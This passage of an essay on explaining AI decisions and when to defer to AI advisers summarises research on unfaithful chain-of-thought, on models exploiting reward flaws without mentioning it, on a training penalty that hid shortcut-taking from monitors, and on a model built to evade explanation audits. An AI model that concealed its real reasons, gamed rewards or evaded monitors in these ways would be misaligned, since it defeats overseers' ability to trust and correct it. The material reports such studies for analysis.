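One popular solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with a comparison applicant and changes her facts to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each change moves the score. It then averages the results over every possible order. Three facts give only eight combinations to score, but 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is far too many to score them all, so the software scores a sample and estimates the rest. Many of the combinations also describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with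 thirty years in the same job. The network wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its scores for them may mean very little.

Another method, LIME, generates made-up applicants who differ slightly from the real one and gets the network's score for each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum that roughly matches those scores, giving most importance to the made-up applicants most like her. On the Dublin model, this would recover the weights 2, −3 and 1. A neural network's scores generally don't follow a single weighted sum, so the match is close for applicants very like her and worse for those who differ more. The analyst has to choose how wide a range of applicants to cover.

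Methods of explaining a decision can disagree even when none is mistaken. Suppose a network gives 8 points to an applicant with no warning signs, and 2 points to anyone who has defaulted on a loan, lost a court case over a debt, or both. If an applicant has done both, removing either fact alone leaves her score at 2, so a method that changes one fact at a time attributes nothing to either. Shapley's method attributes −3 to each, because it averages over the orders in which the facts can be added, and whichever comes first lowers her score by six points while the second changes nothing. A counterfactual explanation would be that she needed to be free of both. Neither fact passes Taylor's test for having made a difference, but it would be absurd to tell her that neither mattered.

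In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular explanation methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often ranked the features differently. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work. The data scientists had no agreed way to settle them and tended to use whichever method they preferred.

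A dishonest developer can also exploit the invented applicants. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real criminal defendants by their race but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial. SHAP is a widely used program based on Shapley's method. Like LIME, it sends a model mostly artificial records, so both programs often pointed to the harmless feature and missed race. Someone who relies on an explanation like this has to trust the people who built the model, or find an auditor who can test it with realistic records.

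### Reasoning in words

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but their training doesn't guarantee that the explanations include everything that affected the answers. They learn to produce text that leads to good answers or pleases their trainers. Many now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to the answer. If a bank used one of these models to assess loan applications, the model might write a page about the applicant's debts and employment before recommending a refusal. That page would look like the kind of reason Taylor thought automated systems couldn't give, but it could omit something that affected the recommendation.

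Researchers can test this by trying to influence a model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that the answer is, say, C. If the model switches from another answer to C, the hint probably caused the change. Some switches would have happened anyway, so the researchers need to correct for chance. Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer 30 times and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. If about 5 of the switches were random, the hint caused about 25, and the model acknowledged it about 40% of the time.

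In an early experiment of this kind, Miles Turpin and colleagues hinted at an answer without stating it, by showing two language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. It fell further, by as much as 36 percentage points, when the prompt instead included a user's suggestion of which answer was right. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) reports that only one of 426 explanations supporting a biased answer mentioned what had biased it. The others gave reasons about the subject of the question, which often sounded sensible.

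In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. In one, the user remarked that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that involved something improper, the figures were 20% and 29%.

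Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens (words or parts of words) when it failed to mention a hint and about 1,440 when it did mention one, so it wasn't leaving hints out to save space. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks in which a planted flaw gave full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

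These results don't show that written reasoning is useless. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the professor. When they gave models tasks that were too hard to do without written steps, the models had difficulty hiding what they were doing. Researchers can also test whether the steps matter by inserting a mistake into them. If the answer changes, the model was using what it had written, and if the answer stays the same, the text may have had little effect on it.

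The causes that decision-subjects worry about most, such as a name or an address, can influence a model without it writing anything down. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several language models decide which job applicants to interview. Once they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% depending on the applicant's race or sex, with the models favouring black and female candidates. Some models could work out an applicant's race from the college she had attended. None of this was visible in the written reasoning, so a rejected candidate who read it would have found only remarks about skills and experience.

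Models also depend less on written steps than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models can solve increasingly hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What happens when training punishes the reasoning

If a model's reasoning shows it doing something wrong, an obvious response is to penalise the model for that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warned that written reasoning gives a useful but imperfect view of a model, and that developers' choices could easily spoil that view. Google later published figures from a case in which this seems to have happened by accident.

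*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high mark without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. By the end of the run, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the training had worked.

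But the model hadn't stopped taking shortcuts. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

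The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. In a similar run, where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning them in the first run because of the penalty, not because models naturally become less open as they learn.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same problem could affect an institution that explains its decisions. Suppose a bank notices that its model sometimes cites an applicant's postcode, and trains it until it stops. The bank may end up with a model that still uses postcodes but doesn't mention them in its refusal letters. To find out, it would have to change the postcodes on some applications and see whether the decisions changed.

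### Reading the activity inside a model

A network answers a question by turning the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passing them from layer to layer. Anything that affected the answer must have done so through these numbers, so a researcher who understood them could explain a decision without relying on the model's own description of it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this for individual parts of a network.

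Its original aim was to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts. One obstacle was that many neurons, the network's basic units, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In a well-known image model, for instance, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so they store several concepts in each neuron. Researchers then trained a second model to separate these concepts.

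In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so researchers have more need of tools for examining what happens inside them.

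Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, defends the original goal, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can now be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In the network with the cat-and-car neuron, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them were. Even if the hypothesis is right, someone explaining a particular decision would still have to find which neurons mattered to it, just as someone who knows every word in a 10,000-page contract still has to find the clauses that apply to a case.

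Anthropic has had more success with translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, on the theory that a description must contain a lot of information about an activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it. They measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

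FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A description no more useful than guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The descriptions tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't prove that a description is true, since the training never directly rewards truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line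 with a word like "mouse" or "house" instead. So the description had captured something that influenced the answer, though the method for changing it was unreliable.

The descriptions have also helped to solve real puzzles. An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that it had taken them for native Russian speakers on the basis of spurious clues. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found evidence that people could check for themselves: prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

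The descriptions need to be checked because they can contain invented details. One referred to a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that false statements about a model's reasoning would be much harder to catch than false statements about what it has read. The company's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them in other ways.

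In one test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, so they knew the right answer. AI auditors given these descriptions discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without them. The descriptions helped, but auditors who had them still failed in most attempts.

Such tools may also fail to explain a decision, because a model can represent a fact that doesn't affect its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions revealed traits the model had inferred from context, such as a user's sex or occupation. If a lender's model has inferred that an applicant is a woman, she has a reason to be suspicious, but this doesn't show that her sex affected the decision. Somebody would have to alter the part of the model's activity that represents her sex and see whether the recommendation changed. When Karvonen and Marks removed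 the internal signals for race and sex from their hiring models, the differences in interview rates became much smaller.

Anthropic now bases its monitoring of some deployed models on methods that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An applicant is also unlikely to benefit from them soon, because they require access to the network's internal activity and, according to Anthropic, take hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

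### How well people explain themselves

A loan officer can at least tell an applicant why she refused the loan, but what she says may not be true either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but none mentioned its position. When asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly all of them denied it.

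Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, which closely resembles the tests on language models. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped.

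Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, using the same common sense that an outsider would use. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, students read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The experimenters varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. For most of the ratings, the students were poor at identifying which details had affected them, but their answers closely matched the guesses of other people who had never seen the file. The exception was intelligence, where the students correctly cited her grades, probably because common sense is right about that.

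If people explain themselves this way, a language model may do something similar. It has learned from human writing what a good reason for refusing a loan sounds like, and it could give such a reason whether or not that reason affected its decision.

In a study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. In some trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed in no more than about a quarter of those trials. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes praised features, such as earrings, that only the woman in the other photograph had.

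Choosing the prettier of two strangers doesn't matter much, and a judge who has spent a week on a case should know more about her reasons than someone making that choice. The experiments show that people can sincerely give false explanations, but they don't measure how often professionals do so. People may also be able to get better at recognizing their own reasons. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013 and had a trained interviewer help participants recall how they had made some of their choices. Participants noticed the switch 80% of the time when they had this help.

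Language models may also have some access to their own workings. In a 2025 paper published on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey inserted the internal activity for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about 20% of the time. That is too unreliable a basis for the reasons in a refusal letter, but it would be hard to explain if models could only guess at plausible reasons, as an outsider would.

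The evidence therefore supports Zerilli and his co-authors' claim that we overestimate how well people can explain their decisions. But we can test a model's decisions in ways we can't test a person's. A bank can't ask a loan officer to forget an application and judge it again with a different name at the top, but it can easily do this with a model, a thousand times if necessary. If the decisions change with the name, the bank has learned that the name affects them, which an explanation from the officer or the model might never have revealed. Experimenters know what to look for because they planted the hint themselves, but the bank can only test the causes that somebody thinks of.

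## When it is reasonable to follow an adviser one does not understand

A bank can test its model on a thousand altered applications, but most people who use an AI adviser can't test it. They see an answer, perhaps with some reasons that may not have produced it. People are often in much the same position with a doctor or a mechanic. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could probably never have some of this evidence. He struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubts he could ever follow the mathematics behind relativity.

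Hardwig thinks it is rational for a layperson to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she doesn't know those reasons or couldn't understand them. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, she would end up with cruder beliefs, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. On his view, a patient can ask for a second opinion, and she can refuse to defer if she learns that her doctor is lying or protecting a colleague, but she shouldn't read up on her symptoms and diagnose herself.

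Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

An opaque AI adviser doesn't quite fit this account. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and in the physics paper somebody could presumably defend each number. If a patient relies on a doctor who relies on an opaque model, nobody at the end of the chain can give the reasons for the diagnosis, and the doctor has only a record of how often the model is right. Hardwig denies that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are evidence for what the expert says, but Ben Almassi argues in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that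 they are. If Almassi is right, a good record can support a diagnosis even when nobody can give any other reason for it, which is close to Durán and Jongsma's view of reliable systems.

### Choosing between experts

Hardwig admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how she could decide which of two experts to trust when they disagree and she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a woman's mole is cancerous.

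A layperson choosing between two experts who disagree probably can't judge their arguments directly, because she doesn't know whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she can judge them indirectly, by noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since a well-coached witness has both. An image classifier offers no arguments to judge. A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, so doing well in a debate is weak evidence that it is right. Its arguments are most useful when she can check them, such as a claim that two of her medicines interact, which she can look up.

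She might also photograph the mole and try a second AI system. If it agrees with the first, the value of that agreement depends on how the two systems make mistakes. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the mole is cancerous, and let X(*H*) and Y(*H*) mean that the first and second systems classify it as cancerous. In Goldman's analysis, the second opinion multiplies the odds of cancer by

P(Y(*H*) | X(*H*) and *H*) ÷ P(Y(*H*) | X(*H*) and not *H*)

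The value of a second system's agreement depends on the ratio of how often it agrees with the first system when the first is right to how often it agrees when the first is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the second opinion adds nothing. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose one in ten such moles is cancerous, and each system flags 90% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If the first system flags a mole, the chance that it is cancerous is 50%. If the second system also flags it, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance rises to 90%. But if the second system repeats 95% of the first one's correct warnings and 60% of its false alarms, its agreement raises the chance to only about 61%. An independent dermatologist who flags 80% of cancerous moles and 20% of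 harmless ones is less accurate than either system, but her agreement with the first system would raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

AI systems can share mistakes because developers often train them on the same public images and text, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. If those images include few moles on dark skin, several systems may misjudge the same patient. Goldman similarly points out that two human experts in one field have often learned from the same third person.

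Credentials are also weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. When a medical student passes an exam, the examiners assume that she knows much of what they didn't ask. But a model may have passed because its training data contained very similar questions. A regulator's approval for a specific task is better evidence, but only for that task.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts, because they aren't under social or economic pressure. The companies that build them are, though. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Buyers of an AI system should be similarly wary of accuracy figures from the company selling it.

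Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can judge an expert's record because some questions become easier to answer with time. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People who check enough predictions like this can tell who is an expert in astronomy without learning the subject.

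Evidence from a track record can be better for an AI system than for a human expert. A hospital can run a model on ten thousand old scans whose results are known, but it can't ask a surgeon to repeat ten thousand old cases. The record applies only to the version tested and to patients like those in the test. If the developer replaces the model, the patient may be relying on a system with hardly any record.

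### Replacing one's own judgement

Someone whose adviser has an excellent record still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues for preemptionism, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons rather than be added to them. The person needn't forget her own reasons, but she should stop basing her belief on them. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Zagzebski thinks we should treat someone as an authority when we conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to give us the truth than working it out ourselves.

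An authority needn't have a mind. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities. On this view, an opaque AI system could be one too.

The main argument for preemptionism comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. If an adviser is right more often than you are, you will be right as often as the adviser if you always follow it, but you risk doing worse if you sometimes overrule it. On the rival "total evidence" view, the adviser's opinion is evidence, possibly very strong, that you should weigh with everything else you know.

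One objection to preemptionism is that an authority may not have considered your reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered his calculations. Defenders of preemptionism reply that an authority will usually have considered a layperson's reasons. That is plausible for a flying instructor and his pupil, but less so for two experts who have seen different evidence.

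### A doctor who disagrees with the scan

Suppose a doctor examines a man with stomach pain and concludes that he has appendicitis. An AI system reads his scan and classifies his appendix as normal. Half of the patients like him have appendicitis. The system diagnoses 95% of these patients correctly and the doctor 80%, whether or not the patients have appendicitis, and the system's mistakes are independent of the doctor's.

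In 1,000 cases, the doctor and the system will both be right 760 times and both wrong 10 times. They will disagree in the other 230, and the system will be right in 190 of those. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right 950 times. If she follows her own examination whenever they disagree, she will be right only 800 times. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would therefore follow the system and make the same diagnoses as a preemptionist.

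But they would differ in how sure they were. A doctor who sets her own findings aside is 95% confident in every diagnosis, although the system is right about 99% of the time when her examination supports it and only 83% of the time when it doesn't. A 17% chance of a missed appendicitis is a good reason to keep the man in hospital and repeat the scan, but a 1% chance probably isn't. Jäger reports a related argument by Katherine Dormandy that an authority's opinion supports a belief better when combined with an independent reason of one's own.

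The doctor should also sometimes reach a different diagnosis from the system's. Suppose that in a few cases the signs are so clear that her examination is right 98% of the time. When she disagrees with the system in one of those cases, she is right 72% of the time. A preemptionist could reply that doctors are bad at recognising such cases and will overrule the system too often. Whether they do depends on how people use advice, which researchers have measured. Zagzebski still expects people to use some judgement. She says that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as an authority.

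Lange defends a total evidence view for AI, on which people should by default defer strongly to a system that has proved more reliable than they are. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: when the question falls outside the area where developers have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable adviser disagrees, or when they have independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't use. The doctor is in the last situation, because feeling the man's abdomen provides evidence that isn't in the scans the program reads.

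This rule allows her to reconsider, but it doesn't specify how much her finding should count. Slight tenderness and a rigid abdomen are both evidence that the system didn't consider, but they shouldn't affect her diagnosis equally. In this respect, Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism with exceptions than to a method for weighing evidence. To weigh the finding properly, the doctor needs some idea of how often signs like this are right when the scan reader is wrong.

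She also needs to know whether the system has already used her evidence. If it reads only the scan, her examination is new information. If it also reads the patient's notes, including her entry about his tenderness, it may have already given that entry the right weight. She would then be counting the same evidence twice if she used it to overrule the system. But the system may also have ignored the entry. She can't tell which if the system is opaque, although a faithful explanation would show her. A doctor who weighs advice therefore needs to know more about the process than one who just follows it.

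Lange adds that doctors who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. The total evidence view requires them to keep forming their own judgements, which gives hospitals a reason to keep humans involved, apart from questions of responsibility. But this works only if doctors examine patients independently. If they see the system's answer first and then look for signs that fit it, their agreement adds little evidence, much like that of the guru's followers.

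In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Jennifer Lackey argues against a general policy of either replacing our reasons or adding to them. The appendicitis case supports this view to some extent, because the doctor should keep her finding if it is independent of the system's evidence, but should not count it again if the system has already used it correctly.

### Trusting the machine and trusting its makers

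The doctor can have good grounds for relying on the scan reader, but it is harder to see how she could trust it if trust requires good will or commitment. On a view Jäger describes, a colleague who tells her that the appendix looks normal also invites her to trust him that this is true, as if adding "Take my word for it!" If he hadn't looked at the scan, she could complain that he had let her down. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, notes that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack.

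Some philosophers conclude that AI systems can't be authorities either. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if large language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable, they can't be epistemic authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even highly accurate systems lack genuine expertise, and that their accuracy doesn't oblige people to rely on them. Lange, by contrast, thinks we should reject any definition that requires an authority to have beliefs, since some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities.

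Part of this disagreement is about the word "authority". A thermometer can't take responsibility, but a parent should still trust its reading over her own hand on a child's forehead. Accountability isn't necessary if an authority is just a source whose answer should outweigh our own. If an authority must also be accountable for its answers, neither the thermometer nor the scan reader is one. The doctor can accept both points and still follow the scan reader.

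The question of trust matters more when something goes wrong. Suppose the company knew that its system often missed appendicitis in children and left this out of the manual. If the system then missed a child's appendicitis, the parents could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, which had committed to describing its product honestly. They could feel betrayed by the hospital too, if it had promised to monitor the system and never did. The software made no such commitment. A user may feel betrayed by a chatbot that has been friendly for months, but that feeling doesn't show that the chatbot had committed to anything.

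It makes sense to trust the people who build and oversee the system. They can commit to testing it fairly, reporting its faults and telling users when it changes. They can't honestly promise that every answer is right, and they may know no better than a doctor using the system why it gave a particular answer. But trusting them is no substitute for evidence that the system works, since a well-meaning company can still sell a bad model. A hospital that distrusts the company could still rely on the system if independent researchers had tested it thoroughly.

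When such evidence is missing, Lange thinks people can be right to distrust a system and shouldn't be dismissed as hostile to new technology. He also thinks few current systems easily meet the conditions for strong deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have gone through rigorous clinical testing and give doctors a way to question odd results.

### Moral advice

Suppose a woman's father has dementia, and she is deciding whether to move him into a care home, which he once made her promise never to do. An AI adviser might estimate his risk of falling if he stays at home, and she could rely on that estimate as she would on a diagnosis. She might also ask the adviser whether to break her promise.

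In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills argued that there is something wrong with simply accepting someone else's answer to a moral question. In her example, Eleanor realises that eating meat raises moral questions, but instead of thinking about them she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, which would involve being able to explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to a similar case, such as whether to wear leather. Hills thinks this understanding matters because it helps people justify themselves to others and do the right thing for the right reasons, which Eleanor doesn't do if she gives up meat only because her friend said so.

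Zagzebski, by contrast, extends her account of authority to morality and religion. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says she wanted to show that even people who value autonomy can be justified in believing on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. Baril doubts that this works for everyone. For some people, understanding their own reasons on such important matters may be part of living well, so it might be rational for them to work these questions out themselves.

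Two replies to Hills defend deference more directly. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that decent people often ask for moral advice, especially when a choice is hard or they suspect their judgement is biased. The woman might worry that she wants her father to move mainly because she is tired, and ask a friend who has no stake in the decision. In 2014 David Enoch argued that deferring can reduce the risk of doing wrong. He imagines someone who tends to support his country's wars at first, and later concludes that a friend who opposed them was right. If another war is coming and he knows his friend's judgement is better, he should defer to the friend rather than risk supporting an unjust war in order to work out the answer for himself.

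Both replies are weaker if the adviser can't give its reasons. The woman can ask her friend why she should break the promise, so by taking advice she may begin to understand. If a program prints only "break it", she can't learn anything more from it. She may also have to explain her decision to her brother, or to her father on one of his better days, and "the program told me to" would explain very little.

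Enoch's argument would still apply to a program that gives only verdicts if the person consulting it knew that its moral judgement was better than hers. But it is hard to see how she could know this, because she can't check a moral verdict against a later event, as she can a prediction of an eclipse. She could test the program on questions she is already sure about, such as whether it is wrong to steal from her father, but that would show only that it agrees with her on easy cases, and she needs help with a hard one. She can judge a friend's advice partly by knowing his character and hearing his reasons, which she can't do with the program.

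Language models do give reasons, though, and here it matters less whether those reasons produced the answer. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority" as someone who helps people understand a question by suggesting new considerations and showing how they fit together, but who may not know the answer. A model might point out that her father made her promise before either of them could imagine his illness, and ask what he was afraid of at the time. She can judge for herself whether that is a good point, even if the model would have recommended the care home without it. The model might present only one side, so she would do well to ask it for the best case against moving him too. Hills's objection no longer applies once she is using the model to help her think.

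### When the result can be checked

It is much easier to follow an adviser you don't understand if you can check its answer. A clear recent example comes from mathematics. For more than fifteen years, researchers tried to prove a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about polynomials that turn a string of *n* bits into a number between 0 and 1:

If such a polynomial has degree *d* and constant variance, then at least one of its bits has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*).

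Here poly(*d*) means some fixed power of *d*, up to a constant. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that if this is true, quantum computers can't have a dramatic advantage over ordinary computers on yes-or-no questions about random data, when we measure work by how much of the data they need to look up.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof comes with a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood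 it. Four of those experts had already written an explanation for other mathematicians.

Aaronson's second reason is the kind that Hardwig describes, since Aaronson had good reason to think that other people had good reasons. The certificate is different because it supports the proof without anyone having to understand it. Nobody needs to know how the model found the argument, or whether the model is usually right. People still have to trust the checking program, and someone has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, but both are much easier to examine than a neural network.

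An argument that people can follow is not always safer. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a claimed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that experts could read. Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas.

People may want more from a process than a verified result. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof had a Lean certificate before any human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Mathematicians already had strong grounds to believe the theorem, but they still wanted to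 know why it was true and whether its methods could solve other problems.

Most advice can't be checked so completely or so quickly, although it often becomes clearer later whether the advice was right. A surgeon may find out whether the man's appendix was inflamed, and a bank learns whether its borrowers repay. A parole forecast is harder to check, because a board that denies parole never sees what the prisoner would have done if released.

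Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole. The software predicts that 15% of one group of 600 will reoffend, and that 60% of the other 400 will. The board releases the 600 and keeps the 400 in prison. Ninety of those it releases reoffend, as predicted. This is evidence that the software works well for the first group, but the board learns little from it about the second. It would see the same results if the true figure for the second group were 20% instead of 60%. At 60%, 160 of the 400 kept in prison would not have reoffended if released, and at 20%, 320 would not have.

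Researchers can partly remedy this by looking at similar prisoners whom a more lenient board released, or by following people after their sentences end, though by then they are older and may have changed. A board could also release some high-risk prisoners at random, but it would have to explain this to anyone they harmed. These methods can show how accurate the forecasts are for a group, but not whether the board was right to refuse to release a particular man.

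The board may learn from the newspapers that someone it released has committed a serious crime, but it can't learn whether someone it kept in prison would have committed one. If it learned only from its visible mistakes, it would become steadily more cautious, and its record would seem to improve as it kept more harmless people in prison. A prisoner who thinks he is harmless can't point to a result that proves it. He can only challenge how the board reached its decision, for example by showing that the software used a conviction that wasn't his.

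## Whether explanations help people use AI advice well

A doctor who weighs an AI system's advice against her own examination can do better than one who always follows it, but only if she can tell when the advice is likely to be wrong. Explanations might help her do that. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks with known answers and counting how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

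### Two ways to misuse advice

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, and over-reliance means following advice that is wrong.

| | Follows the advice | Rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This table doesn't show whether the advice made any difference. A radiologist who had already spotted a tumour before the program flagged it would have been right without the program. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them any advice. They then look only at cases where exactly one of the two is right, and calculate two rates:

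relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who never changes her mind scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Using advice well means scoring high on both.

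Some studies ask people how much they trust a system instead. A rise in trust is an improvement only if it depends on how accurate the system is. If explanations increase doctors' trust in a scan reader equally whether it is right 95% or 60% of the time, they make the less accurate reader more dangerous. People are not very sensitive to accuracy to begin with. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman describes, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told that it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time.

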